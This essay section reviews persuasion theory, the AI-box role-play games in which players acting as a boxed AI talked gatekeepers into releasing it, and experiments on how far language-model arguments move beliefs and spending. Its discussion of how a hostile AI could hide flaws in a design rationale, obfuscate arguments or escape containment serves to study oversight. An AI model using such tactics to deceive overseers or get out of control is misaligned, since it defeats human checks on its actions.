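Suppose the sender knows fifty designs that could power a town and chooses the one that would also work as a radio beacon. All fifty would provide cheap electricity, so that benefit, though real, cannot explain the choice. The recipients can therefore ask why they should build this design rather than another that does the same job. They should also closely examine any component that the stated purpose does not require.

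A mismatch between stated and actual reasons doesn't prove bad faith, though. Barnes and Christiano point out that honest experts often reach a conclusion by intuition and shortcuts, then have to construct a different argument for a lay judge. If an AI recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, they specifically want it to tell people what those consequences are.

### The prosecutor and the judge

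A sender could influence even a perfectly rational reader who allows for all these tricks. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses and forensic tests to use, and must report the full result. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation and convict 30% if the investigation were perfect.

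The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates the innocent three times in seven. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating report therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for this judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants despite knowing what the prosecutor is doing.

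The judge has made no error of reasoning. Following the reports leads to 30 correct convictions, 40 correct acquittals and 30 innocent people in prison. That is the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone. On average, the judge is no better or worse off for having listened, and only the prosecutor has benefited.

The energy source could follow the same pattern. Suppose the prior probability that the design is safe is 0.9, and the government will build it if the probability reaches 0.95. A sender that could choose the safety tests would want tests that pass every safe design and 47% of the dangerous ones. A pass would raise the probability to 0.95, so the government would build 94.7% of the designs it received, including nearly half of the dangerous ones.

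This result requires a sender committed to a known strategy. The prosecutor chooses an investigation before anyone knows the outcome, the judge knows what the investigation involves, and the prosecutor cannot hide the outcome. Kamenica and Gentzkow think some real situations come close, such as clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling patients. Nobody on Earth could hold an alien sender to such a commitment. An AI comes closer, because its developers can stop training it, run it on many problems with known answers, and learn how it reports on safe and dangerous designs. This works only if it reports the same way outside the tests.

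*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines a sender that is only partly committed. A central bank publishes its official report with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message a political leader prefers. A firm must decide how much to invest without knowing which one it has received. People who suspected that somebody had tampered with their AI would have the same difficulty.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who can commit, as in their model, gains at least as much from a rational reader as a sender could under any other rules of communication. Even that gain is limited, because the probabilities a rational reader might end up with must average out to the prior. If the prior is *p* and the reader acts only at a probability of at least *t*, the reader will act at most *p* / *t* of the time. For the judge, this is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. If the government insisted on a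 probability of 0.999 before it built anything, no sender could get as many as 1% of its dangerous designs built.

This formula does not include the sender's intelligence, but it assumes that the reader knows how often each kind of sender would produce each possible message and can work out what follows. People reading the work of a superior intelligence cannot list the arguments it might have made, let alone say how often a hostile version would make them. If they think a hostile sender succeeds 1% of the time when it succeeds 60% of the time, their confidence will be 0.999 when it should be 0.93.

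### Cheap talk

A sender that hasn't committed in advance to how it will report the facts can write whatever suits it once it knows them. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the reader cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such messages can still convey some information when the sender's interests differ somewhat from the reader's. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls into. Messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

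Suppose the best number of energy sources for a country to build lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely. The sender knows the number but always wants the country to build 10 more. Readers cannot trust an exact figure, because the sender would inflate it, but they can trust the sender to say whether the number is below or above 30. Readers who hear "below 30" will build 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above 30" will build 65. When the true number is exactly 30, the sender would like 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It prefers to say "below 30" when the true number is lower and "above 30" when it is higher. If the sender wanted 25 extra instead of 10, no such dividing line would exist, and readers could learn nothing from its messages.

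A hostile sender that wants people to build a dangerous device shares no interests with them on this point. It loses nothing by writing "The device is safe," and will write this whether or not it is true. The statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence of safety, unless the rationale contains something readers can verify.

The recipients do not know whether the sender is hostile, and a hostile sender can exploit this by making modest claims. *Strategic truth and deception* models a buyer who must accept or reject a product without knowing its quality or whether the seller is neutral or biased. The neutral seller tells the truth, while the biased one hides its bias by exaggerating less than it could. Similarly, a hostile alien might promise enough electricity for a town when it could have promised enough for a continent, so modest claims are weak evidence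 of good intentions.

### What silence reveals

Readers do much better if the sender can hide facts but cannot misstate them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) analyses a salesman under this restriction. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be, which forces the salesman to disclose everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument a year earlier.

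Suppose an energy source may run for between one and ten years before it leaks, and the sender can prove the true figure. A sender with a ten-year device will prove it, because silence would make people suspect something worse. Silence then implies nine years at most, so a sender with a nine-year device will also speak up. The same reasoning applies to every device except the one-year device, whose sender gains nothing by revealing the figure. Readers who hear nothing about leaks should therefore assume that the device will leak after a year. This holds even if the sender is hostile, because a hostile sender is also better off proving a good figure than letting people assume the worst.

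But this works only for readers who know that the sender has a figure for leaks. As Milgrom notes, the model assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that scepticism may be enough on its own if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant facts and the other side's preferences. The physicists don't know what the aliens want or which facts matter. If the device produces a kind of radiation that nobody on Earth has discovered, they will not notice that the rationale omits it.

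Readers could assume the worst about everything they cannot rule out, but then they would have to reject every design, even one from an honest sender. If the sender is an AI, they can at least keep asking questions. If the design has a hidden leak, an AI asked "Does anything escape from the casing after the first year?" has to disclose it, lie or refuse to answer, and readers can respond to each of these.

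Even honest senders must leave out some evidence, because readers have limited time. In another version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has more pieces of evidence than the buyer can absorb. He presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every missing piece is no better than the worst of those presented. Buyers can do this only if they know how much evidence there was. Suppose a bad device passes each safety test half the time, and the sender reports seven passes. If the sender ran only seven tests, a bad device had 1 chance in 128 of passing them all, but if the sender ran 20, it had a 94% chance of passing at least seven.

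*Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda, 2011) considers an expert whose arguments people can verify but who cannot prove that there are no others. A biased expert always includes some arguments against the option they prefer, because an honest expert would mention such arguments and leaving them all out would reveal the bias. A rationale for the energy source that admits the device is noisy and needs a rare metal may therefore be less candid than it seems. An earlier version of the paper adds that a biased expert exaggerates more when the audience expects honesty. An AI that has been reliable for years would thus have more to gain from a single misleading report.

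### Would a second expert help?

Courts deal with one-sided evidence by hearing from both sides. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers with opposite aims are almost as useful as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but less so when it is complicated and has many. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between arguers does not generally protect a reader who is naive or poorly informed, though it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate that condition for verifiable messages, finding that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants people to know it.

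An alien message comes without an opposing expert to challenge its rationale. Recipients could ask an AI to do so, but the AI would need to know about the leak, and it might know no more of the new physics than they do. If an AI wrote the rationale, they could have a second AI of similar ability argue against it, as in the debate method that Barnes and Christiano tested. The second AI can expose an omission that it knows about. It has much more trouble with an obfuscated argument, where it can say only that there is probably a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest critic can also say about a sound argument.

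Adding more experts can even leave the reader worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that this can happen when verifiable information is costly to disclose, because each expert may disclose less when others are also disclosing. When it is costly to hide or falsify information instead, the paper finds that under some conditions each expert's openness encourages the others to be open.

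### Is the truth easier to argue for?

dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, argues against *The Bottom Line* that a convincing case is still some evidence, even from someone who decided on the conclusion in advance. A clever arguer with ordinary resources cannot make a convincing case for many false claims, and anyone who often finds false claims convincing needs better standards.

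The same reasoning makes a poor argument from a capable author a bad sign. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* imagines a clever arguer who knows all the facts about the box but can offer only a few odd, inconclusive signs. Buyers should then suspect that the box is empty. If a benign sender convinces its readers 90% of the time and a hostile one 20%, as assumed earlier, an unconvincing rationale lowers the probability that the sender is benign from 0.9 to 0.53. But an alien rationale might also be unconvincing because people had decoded it badly, which would reveal little about the sender.

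The reply is right about many scientific claims. If the physicists pick ten new predictions from the derivation and test them, a false theory with a 50% chance of being right on each one has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten tests. A true theory will pass them all if the experiments are sound. The sender's intelligence helps little here, because its arguments can't change the instrument readings. The reply is also right about mathematical proofs, since a valid proof holds whoever wrote it.

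But a dangerous device can be based on true physics. The rationale for the energy source was entirely accurate, so it would pass all ten tests, as would the rationale for a version without the leak. The tests support the theory very strongly but don't distinguish the two devices.

A rationale from a possibly hostile sender can still be evidence of safety if it makes a specific claim that would be false if the design were harmful, and if readers can test that claim. For example, a sender that knows a device will leak would be lying if it wrote "No radiation will escape from the casing for thirty years", and engineers could test the claim by ageing the materials artificially or running one unit in a remote place. "The reaction produces no smoke" is just as easy to test, but it would be true of both a safe device and a leaking one. The recipients also have to choose the tests themselves, because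 otherwise the sender could steer them towards tests that a dangerous device would pass.

A true answer can be harder to argue for than a false one. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write a case for it that a layperson could verify step by step. An honest superior intelligence might understand the energy source through concepts that humans lack and refuse to offer a simple explanation it knew to be wrong, while a hostile one could offer that explanation. If honest senders convinced their readers 30% of the time and hostile ones 60%, a convincing explanation would lower the probability of an honest sender from 0.9 to 0.82.

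Distrusting an author is still not a good reason to ignore an argument. Yudkowsky warns that "the evidence was filtered" can become an excuse for dismissing anything unwelcome, and that a blue stamp remains evidence. Readers who already know a subject well have probably seen the main facts on both sides, so they can judge an opponent's case largely on its merits. Yudkowsky urges the most caution for people who are hearing about a subject for the first time and from only one side, as the physicists are.

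Recipients also have to estimate the likelihood ratio. An AI's developers can ask it to defend designs they know are dangerous, mix these rationales with honest ones, and count how many of each kind expert reviewers accept. The result would apply to those reviewers and that AI, and a more capable successor might be better at getting dangerous designs accepted. Recipients of an alien message can't run this experiment, so they would have to guess the ratio, which is the most important number in the calculation.

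## What did the AI-box role-plays show?

In 2002 Yudkowsky devised a role-play, the AI-box experiment, to show that a firm decision to refuse, made in advance, can fail. A reader who cannot tell how persuasive a hostile author might be could make the same kind of decision and plan to refuse whatever the text says.

In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) presents the dispute as a familiar conversation. One person proposes keeping a new AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until it has convinced them that it is safe. The other replies that an AI far more capable than a human would talk them into releasing it. The first person cannot imagine anything the AI could say that would persuade them to do so. In a mailing-list post the next day, Yudkowsky wrote that the point of the role-play was to show people who said this that they were wrong.

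One player takes the part of the AI, and the other is the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. They type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by refusing until time runs out. In the first game, Yudkowsky played the AI and promised to pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed to get out. After a game, the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to reveal more. Yudkowsky explained this rule by saying that people who read a transcript would tell themselves they would have resisted that particular argument.

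Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games and won both. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, and David McFadzean in July, with $20 at stake. McFadzean knew about the first result but still could not imagine what might persuade him. Other people then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars to play against them. *AI-box experiment*, an article on a sceptical wiki, quotes him as saying that he played three more games, won the first and lost the next two. He stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. That makes three wins in five games, though his own page of rules lists only the first two games.

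### What counts as a win

Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after the second game, and in most respects they favour the gatekeeper. Gatekeepers may argue illogically, drop out of character or keep refusing, and they have the final word in any dispute over the rules. The AI player cannot offer real money or make real threats. However, gatekeepers have to keep talking until the time is up, and they cannot consult friends or insist that the AI persuade a committee.

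Some of the lesser-known rules limit what the game can reveal about designs. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Accepting a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device doesn't count as release, even though a real AI could use the device to escape. A gatekeeper could therefore win by refusing to release the AI, even after approving a machine that would kill everyone.

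The AI player also controls many of the facts. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type "here's a cure", and both players must assume that the AI has provided one. If the gatekeeper then tests the cure, the AI player decides what happens to the patients. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper sees in the AI's source code, because, Yudkowsky argues, a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. This is a weaker reason for letting the AI player decide the result of a clinical trial. A boxed AI might design a drug whose harm appears only after the trial ends, but it cannot change what the doctors observe. The game therefore leaves out the independent check, a test of a design whose result does not depend on the AI's honesty.

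The role-plays also leave out the rationale for the design. No human player can write a working blueprint for a nanomachine, so the player can only mention one in the chat. The gatekeeper never has to judge whether a long derivation is sound or what it omits.

Yudkowsky suggested variants closer to the problem of a design from a stranger. In one, the players agree beforehand that people decoded the AI from an interstellar signal. In another, the AI can also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a Trojan Horse gift, and a third person reads the chat and judges whether this happened. Yudkowsky advised setting aside much more time for such games, and said he didn't have it. The judge's job would also be difficult because there would be no actual gift to examine.

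The standard scoring can record a loss for the AI even when the gatekeeper has made large concessions. In one ordinary game, the AI player lost after two hours and 20 minutes, complaining that it had felt like dealing with a bureaucracy. By then the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and to constant video from people's phones. The gatekeeper had also allowed the release of nanobots into the atmosphere. The AI had designed the nanobots, and the gatekeeper's engineers had verified them. The AI player accepted that none of this counted as getting out.

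In the discussion that followed, one reader thought an AI could easily build a small flaw into the nanobots that would damage the ecosystem without anyone noticing in time. Another replied that engineers have good tools for analysing blueprints, and that a design more complicated than its purpose requires would look suspicious. The game could not settle this, because there were no real nanobots to analyse and the standard rules would have let the AI player dictate the engineers' findings.

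### Later games

Most later players have come from LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The table lists Yudkowsky's games and the best-known later ones.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money riding on the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | AI got out |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | AI got out |
| Later | Yudkowsky | Three people | Up to $5,000 | AI got out once in three games |
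| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | Not stated | AI stayed in |
| 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not stated | AI gave up |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | AI got out |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | AI stayed in |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | AI stayed in |
| By end of 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not stated | AI got out |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | AI got out |
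| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | AI got out |

The AI got out in seven of these 13 games, but this is weak evidence of how often an AI player usually wins. In the comments on *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage remarked that wins for the AI were the exception among the many games people had played. Other forum members mention easy wins as gatekeepers that they never wrote up. The largest series is also the least informative. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games without a time limit, against people he had approached himself, and won many but not all.

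Tuxedage's win against SoundLogic is one of the better documented results. SoundLogic had won every previous game as gatekeeper, and a third person read the log and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. Before the game, SoundLogic estimated a 1% chance of losing, then raised it to 10% after hearing about Tuxedage's earlier games. Tuxedage also asked how likely a real boxed AI would be to beat SoundLogic, who said 30% before the game and at least 99% after it. SoundLogic later no longer stood by the decision to release the AI, and described having gone through a phase of wanting to let it out.

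For the game against Alexei, the players agreed that the gatekeeper, rather than the AI player, would decide the facts of the imagined world. Alexei worried that an AI player who could invent those facts might win too easily. If the AI argued that 150,000 people died for every day it spent in the box, Alexei could answer that in this world nobody died. Alexei won, but believed the AI would have won under the original rules. Tuxedage thought the change made winning harder, but blamed the defeat on misjudging Alexei's personality and on Alexei having to leave as soon as the time was up.

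This is the closest any of these games came to testing what happens when an AI loses control of the evidence. It was still a poor imitation of an independent check, because Alexei could invent facts as freely as an AI player normally does, whereas real recipients would have to discover them. A gatekeeper also doesn't need this power to win. Tuxedage's next opponent held out for five hours without it, though that gatekeeper said the game was close.

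pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, published most of the log of a win, with the gatekeeper's consent. The gatekeeper had put the AI's chance at 0%. One commenter reacted much as Yudkowsky had predicted, writing that they would never have done what this gatekeeper did if they were worried about the AI being unfriendly. But the same commenter found the log convincing evidence that somebody would release a real AI. Another thought that publishing logs did far more than secrecy to make an escape seem plausible.

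Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, had also thought losing was impossible. The AI player was a housemate, Ra, and the two typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours. They bet no money and did not announce the game publicly beforehand. Datawitch concluded that ordinary people might be easier to manipulate than they think, and that a superintelligent AI would be impossible to resist, which Datawitch had already believed before the game.

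### What the results are worth

Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". For most of the games, outsiders know only who won. Some people suspect that a gatekeeper took a bribe, or agreed to lose so that the public would take AI risk more seriously. The rules require the gatekeeper to announce the release personally. This prevents an AI player from inventing a win, but it doesn't prevent the two players from colluding. Yudkowsky's losses count somewhat against collusion, because a player who relied on it would have had little reason to play two unrigged games for thousands of dollars.

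Better procedures could remove some of this doubt without making private conversations public. The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested that gatekeepers first discuss publicly why they intend to refuse, so that everyone could see how committed they were. A commenter on Datawitch's account proposed that someone trusted read the log and answer a few set questions, such as whether there had been a bribe.

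The stakes are another difficulty, because Yudkowsky won both games played for trivial sums but only one of the three played for large ones. The wiki article instead attributes the results to his beating his own followers and losing to outsiders. These explanations are hard to separate with only five games, especially as the opponents' beliefs also differed. The first two could not imagine an AI persuading them, whereas Yudkowsky thought the other three were mostly curious. The gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game later said that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason to win, and he still supported boxing as a precaution. Russell Wallace, who won one of the other two high-stakes games, took the question of release seriously but wrote that "at no point was I on the verge of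 doing it".

Even a gatekeeper with $5,000 at stake knows that releasing the AI in a role-play will not endanger the world. People might resist much harder if they thought it would. Another commenter pointed out that prisoners and guards are in a similar contest every day, and the guards nearly always win. But a real AI would have much more to offer. A gatekeeper whose child has cancer might find it much harder to refuse a real cure than an imaginary one.

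Despite these weaknesses, the games are relevant to the claim Yudkowsky set out to challenge, that no argument could persuade a committed gatekeeper. That claim is false if even one of the gatekeepers' losses was genuine. And if an ordinary person can sometimes win in a few hours, a far more capable mind with weeks to prepare would presumably do better. How much better depends on whether persuasive power keeps rising with intelligence, which contests between humans can't establish.

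A low success rate could still matter if the AI gets many attempts. An AI with a 1% chance of persuading each gatekeeper would have about an 87% chance of getting out at least once in 200 independent attempts. Defenders can reduce this risk by allowing fewer attempts, or by requiring several people to agree before anyone opens the box.

No published study appears to have put a language model in the AI's role against human gatekeepers. In a related experiment, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models could outdo people who were paid to persuade. But participants became less compliant over repeated interactions once they saw that the AI was unreliable. In the standard box game, a gatekeeper might never learn that the AI is unreliable, because the AI player decides whether its advice turns out to be good.

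### From a conversation to a fixed text

The AI players relied heavily on conversation and on knowing their opponents. Tuxedage studied SoundLogic in advance and said that a high proportion of the arguments were tailored to that person, and Ra lived with Datawitch. Someone who writes a static message can't converse with the reader, and an alien writer probably wouldn't know the reader either.

Readers can also put the text down, show it to colleagues and come back to it next month, which the rules don't let gatekeepers do. If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. SoundLogic's change of mind suggests that a real week to think might matter, at least for a design like the energy source, which nobody can build on impulse.

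The result that carries over best to reading a design rationale is that gatekeepers underestimated their chance of losing. Five of those in the table estimated that chance before playing, and none put it above 10%. Three of them lost. If 10% had been right for all five, the probability of three or more losses would have been under 1%. People who lose unexpectedly are more likely to write about it, so the true rate of such surprises is probably lower. But Alexei, who won, also concluded that failing to think of an argument that would persuade you is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. Readers of a rationale who feel sure they would notice a trick are relying on the same kind of estimate.

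Yudkowsky proposed a harder version that is closer to a fixed text. The gatekeeper may destroy the AI at any moment and has promised to do so immediately, so the AI can count on only one sentence. Yudkowsky had never played this version, but gave himself a decent chance against someone who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box. A reader replied that greater intelligence must stop helping below some length, since even the best possible single character would convince nobody. That limit probably doesn't matter for the energy source, whose derivation runs to hundreds of pages.

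## How far do AI-written arguments move beliefs and choices?

The AI-box games set one person against another, and outsiders know little about what happened in most of them. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on AI persuasion, using real language models and tens of thousands of participants. In most of these experiments, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it with a model told to argue for one side, and rate it again. A control group talks about something else. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points. An effect of 10 points means that the average rating ended up 10 points higher than it would have otherwise, not that one person in ten changed sides.

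### Against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

The first experiment covered ten British policy questions. The human persuaders were 132 randomly recruited online workers, 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. The AI beat the tournament's top performers by 5.6 points and the random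 workers by 8.2. In a later experiment, it beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, by 5.9 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then brought 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

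Slowing the AI down worked much better. It normally sent about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's lead apparently came from how much it could write in the time, not from better wording.

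The human debaters had to compose every message during the conversation, and could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The author of a rationale writes it before anyone starts reading, so a human with a few months could make it as long as they liked, just as an AI or an alien could. The AI's lead over the debaters is therefore weak evidence that it would also write a more persuasive document.

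Ordinary political advertising is a lower standard of comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, though some were much better than others.

### More claims, true or false

Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, seems to explain most of the AI's advantage. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, average claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

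This evidence rests on only thirteen averages, and the number of claims each persuader made was not randomly assigned. The limit on the AI also changed its speed and length together. But an earlier and larger set of experiments points the same way. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The models used eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the other person's moral values. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

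It isn't clear why a larger number of arguments is more persuasive. Each one might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, a rationale of several hundred pages could impress readers who had absorbed very little of it.

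In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion, and participants barely noticed the difference. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

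In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive setups tended to be the least accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of the claims it made were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. They think the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds.

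A superior intelligence might not have to make these errors. It could fill a rationale with true claims and still leave out the radiation leak.

### Text without a conversation

Most of these effects were measured in conversations, but people who receive a rationale may have only a text. In two of the 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved them 6.1 points, and one by GPT-4.5 moved them 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.9 and 3.6 points more, so the short text had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

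Some of the remaining third may also be due to length. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people probably read far more than 200 words. None of these experiments compared a conversation with a static text making the same claims, which would show how much the ability to respond adds to persuasion. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit from this ability in two studies of controversial American issues. Messages that encouraged people to think the issue through in a dialogue were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

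Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested static messages in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They had 24 models write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words about ten American policies, and showed them to some of the 25,982 adults in the study. A message from a model of average size moved people by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but with sharply diminishing returns. The best-fitting curve predicted that a model ten times as large as the leading ones of the time would add less than one point, and one a hundred times as large would add 1.25. No model did significantly better than the human researchers who wrote messages for comparison.

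One possible reason is that larger models were more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and the leading models of 2024 already had perfect scores for this. A 200-word message about a familiar policy may also leave little room for a better writer to be more persuasive. The predictions apply to larger versions of existing models under those conditions, not to a far greater intelligence explaining new physics at length.

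In conversations, how developers trained a model could matter more than its size. The 2025 experiments suggested that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a small version of the strategy of writing many arguments and sending only the one readers will accept. They trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two openly available models, but an average of only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of commercial ones. They suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. A superior intelligence could write many more candidates,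 and more varied ones.

Information about the individual reader made surprisingly little difference. Letting the models use a person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. This suggests that an alien could be persuasive without knowing its individual readers. However, even the models without personal information had a great deal of information about people in general, which an alien might lack.

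### From opinions to money

A changed rating has no consequences for the participant, so some researchers have also asked people to act. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants stated a preference, then either talked to Google's model Gemini 3 Pro or turned over information cards. The cards also presented only one side, so the control group read something like a short rationale. The studies used two versions of the model, both with a hidden goal. One was told to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear, and the other was told not to deceive or invent anything.

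Participants could then commit money. In the policy studies, they could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group that shared their final opinion. In the finance studies, they could stake an extra bonus of about a dollar on the investment plan they had just chosen. In the health studies, they could give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all invented. The percentages below come from the researchers' counts, and "changed sides" refers only to people who started on the opposite side.

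| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The conversations changed far more minds than the cards did in finance, and somewhat more in policy. In health, only the manipulative AI changed more minds than the cards. The AI had less effect on whether people staked their bonus. The difference was statistically significant only in finance, where the odds of staking it were 1.38 times as high after talking to the AI with only a hidden goal, and 1.52 times as high after talking to the manipulative one. This result partly reflects confidence, because people staked the money on whichever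 plan they had chosen, even if the AI hadn't recommended it.

The health cards were written as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. They changed more minds than the cards in the other two domains, which may show what a good static text can do. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants may have found reviews more appealing than the analysts' views and search results on the other cards. They also point out that the AI was less engaging in the health domain, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards, so the health cards were compared with a weaker alternative.

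Manipulative techniques did not clearly make the AI more persuasive. In the policy conversations, they appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other AI, but the two persuaded about equally well. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, although these are correlations and may reflect which participants provoked such appeals. A hostile author might therefore do just as well with a sober rationale as with a frightening one, and readers who watch for emotional pressure would find nothing suspicious in the sober one.

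The fourth of the 2026 experiments produced a much larger effect on spending. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

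People also follow an AI's recommendations when choosing products. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants picked a book from a selection in which one in five was sponsored, so random choice would have given 20%. In the condition that favoured the sponsor most, 61% chose a sponsored book. In the weakest condition, 22% did, which is no different from chance.

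The worst outcome in each of these experiments was losing a small bonus or getting a disappointing book, and donating a pound to a real charity is not a mistake. The experiments show that AI-written arguments can affect what people do, but they provide little evidence of how people behave when being wrong would be a disaster.

### How long the effects last

In the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 follow-up, 2,782 people rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable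 effect on how much the participants gave.

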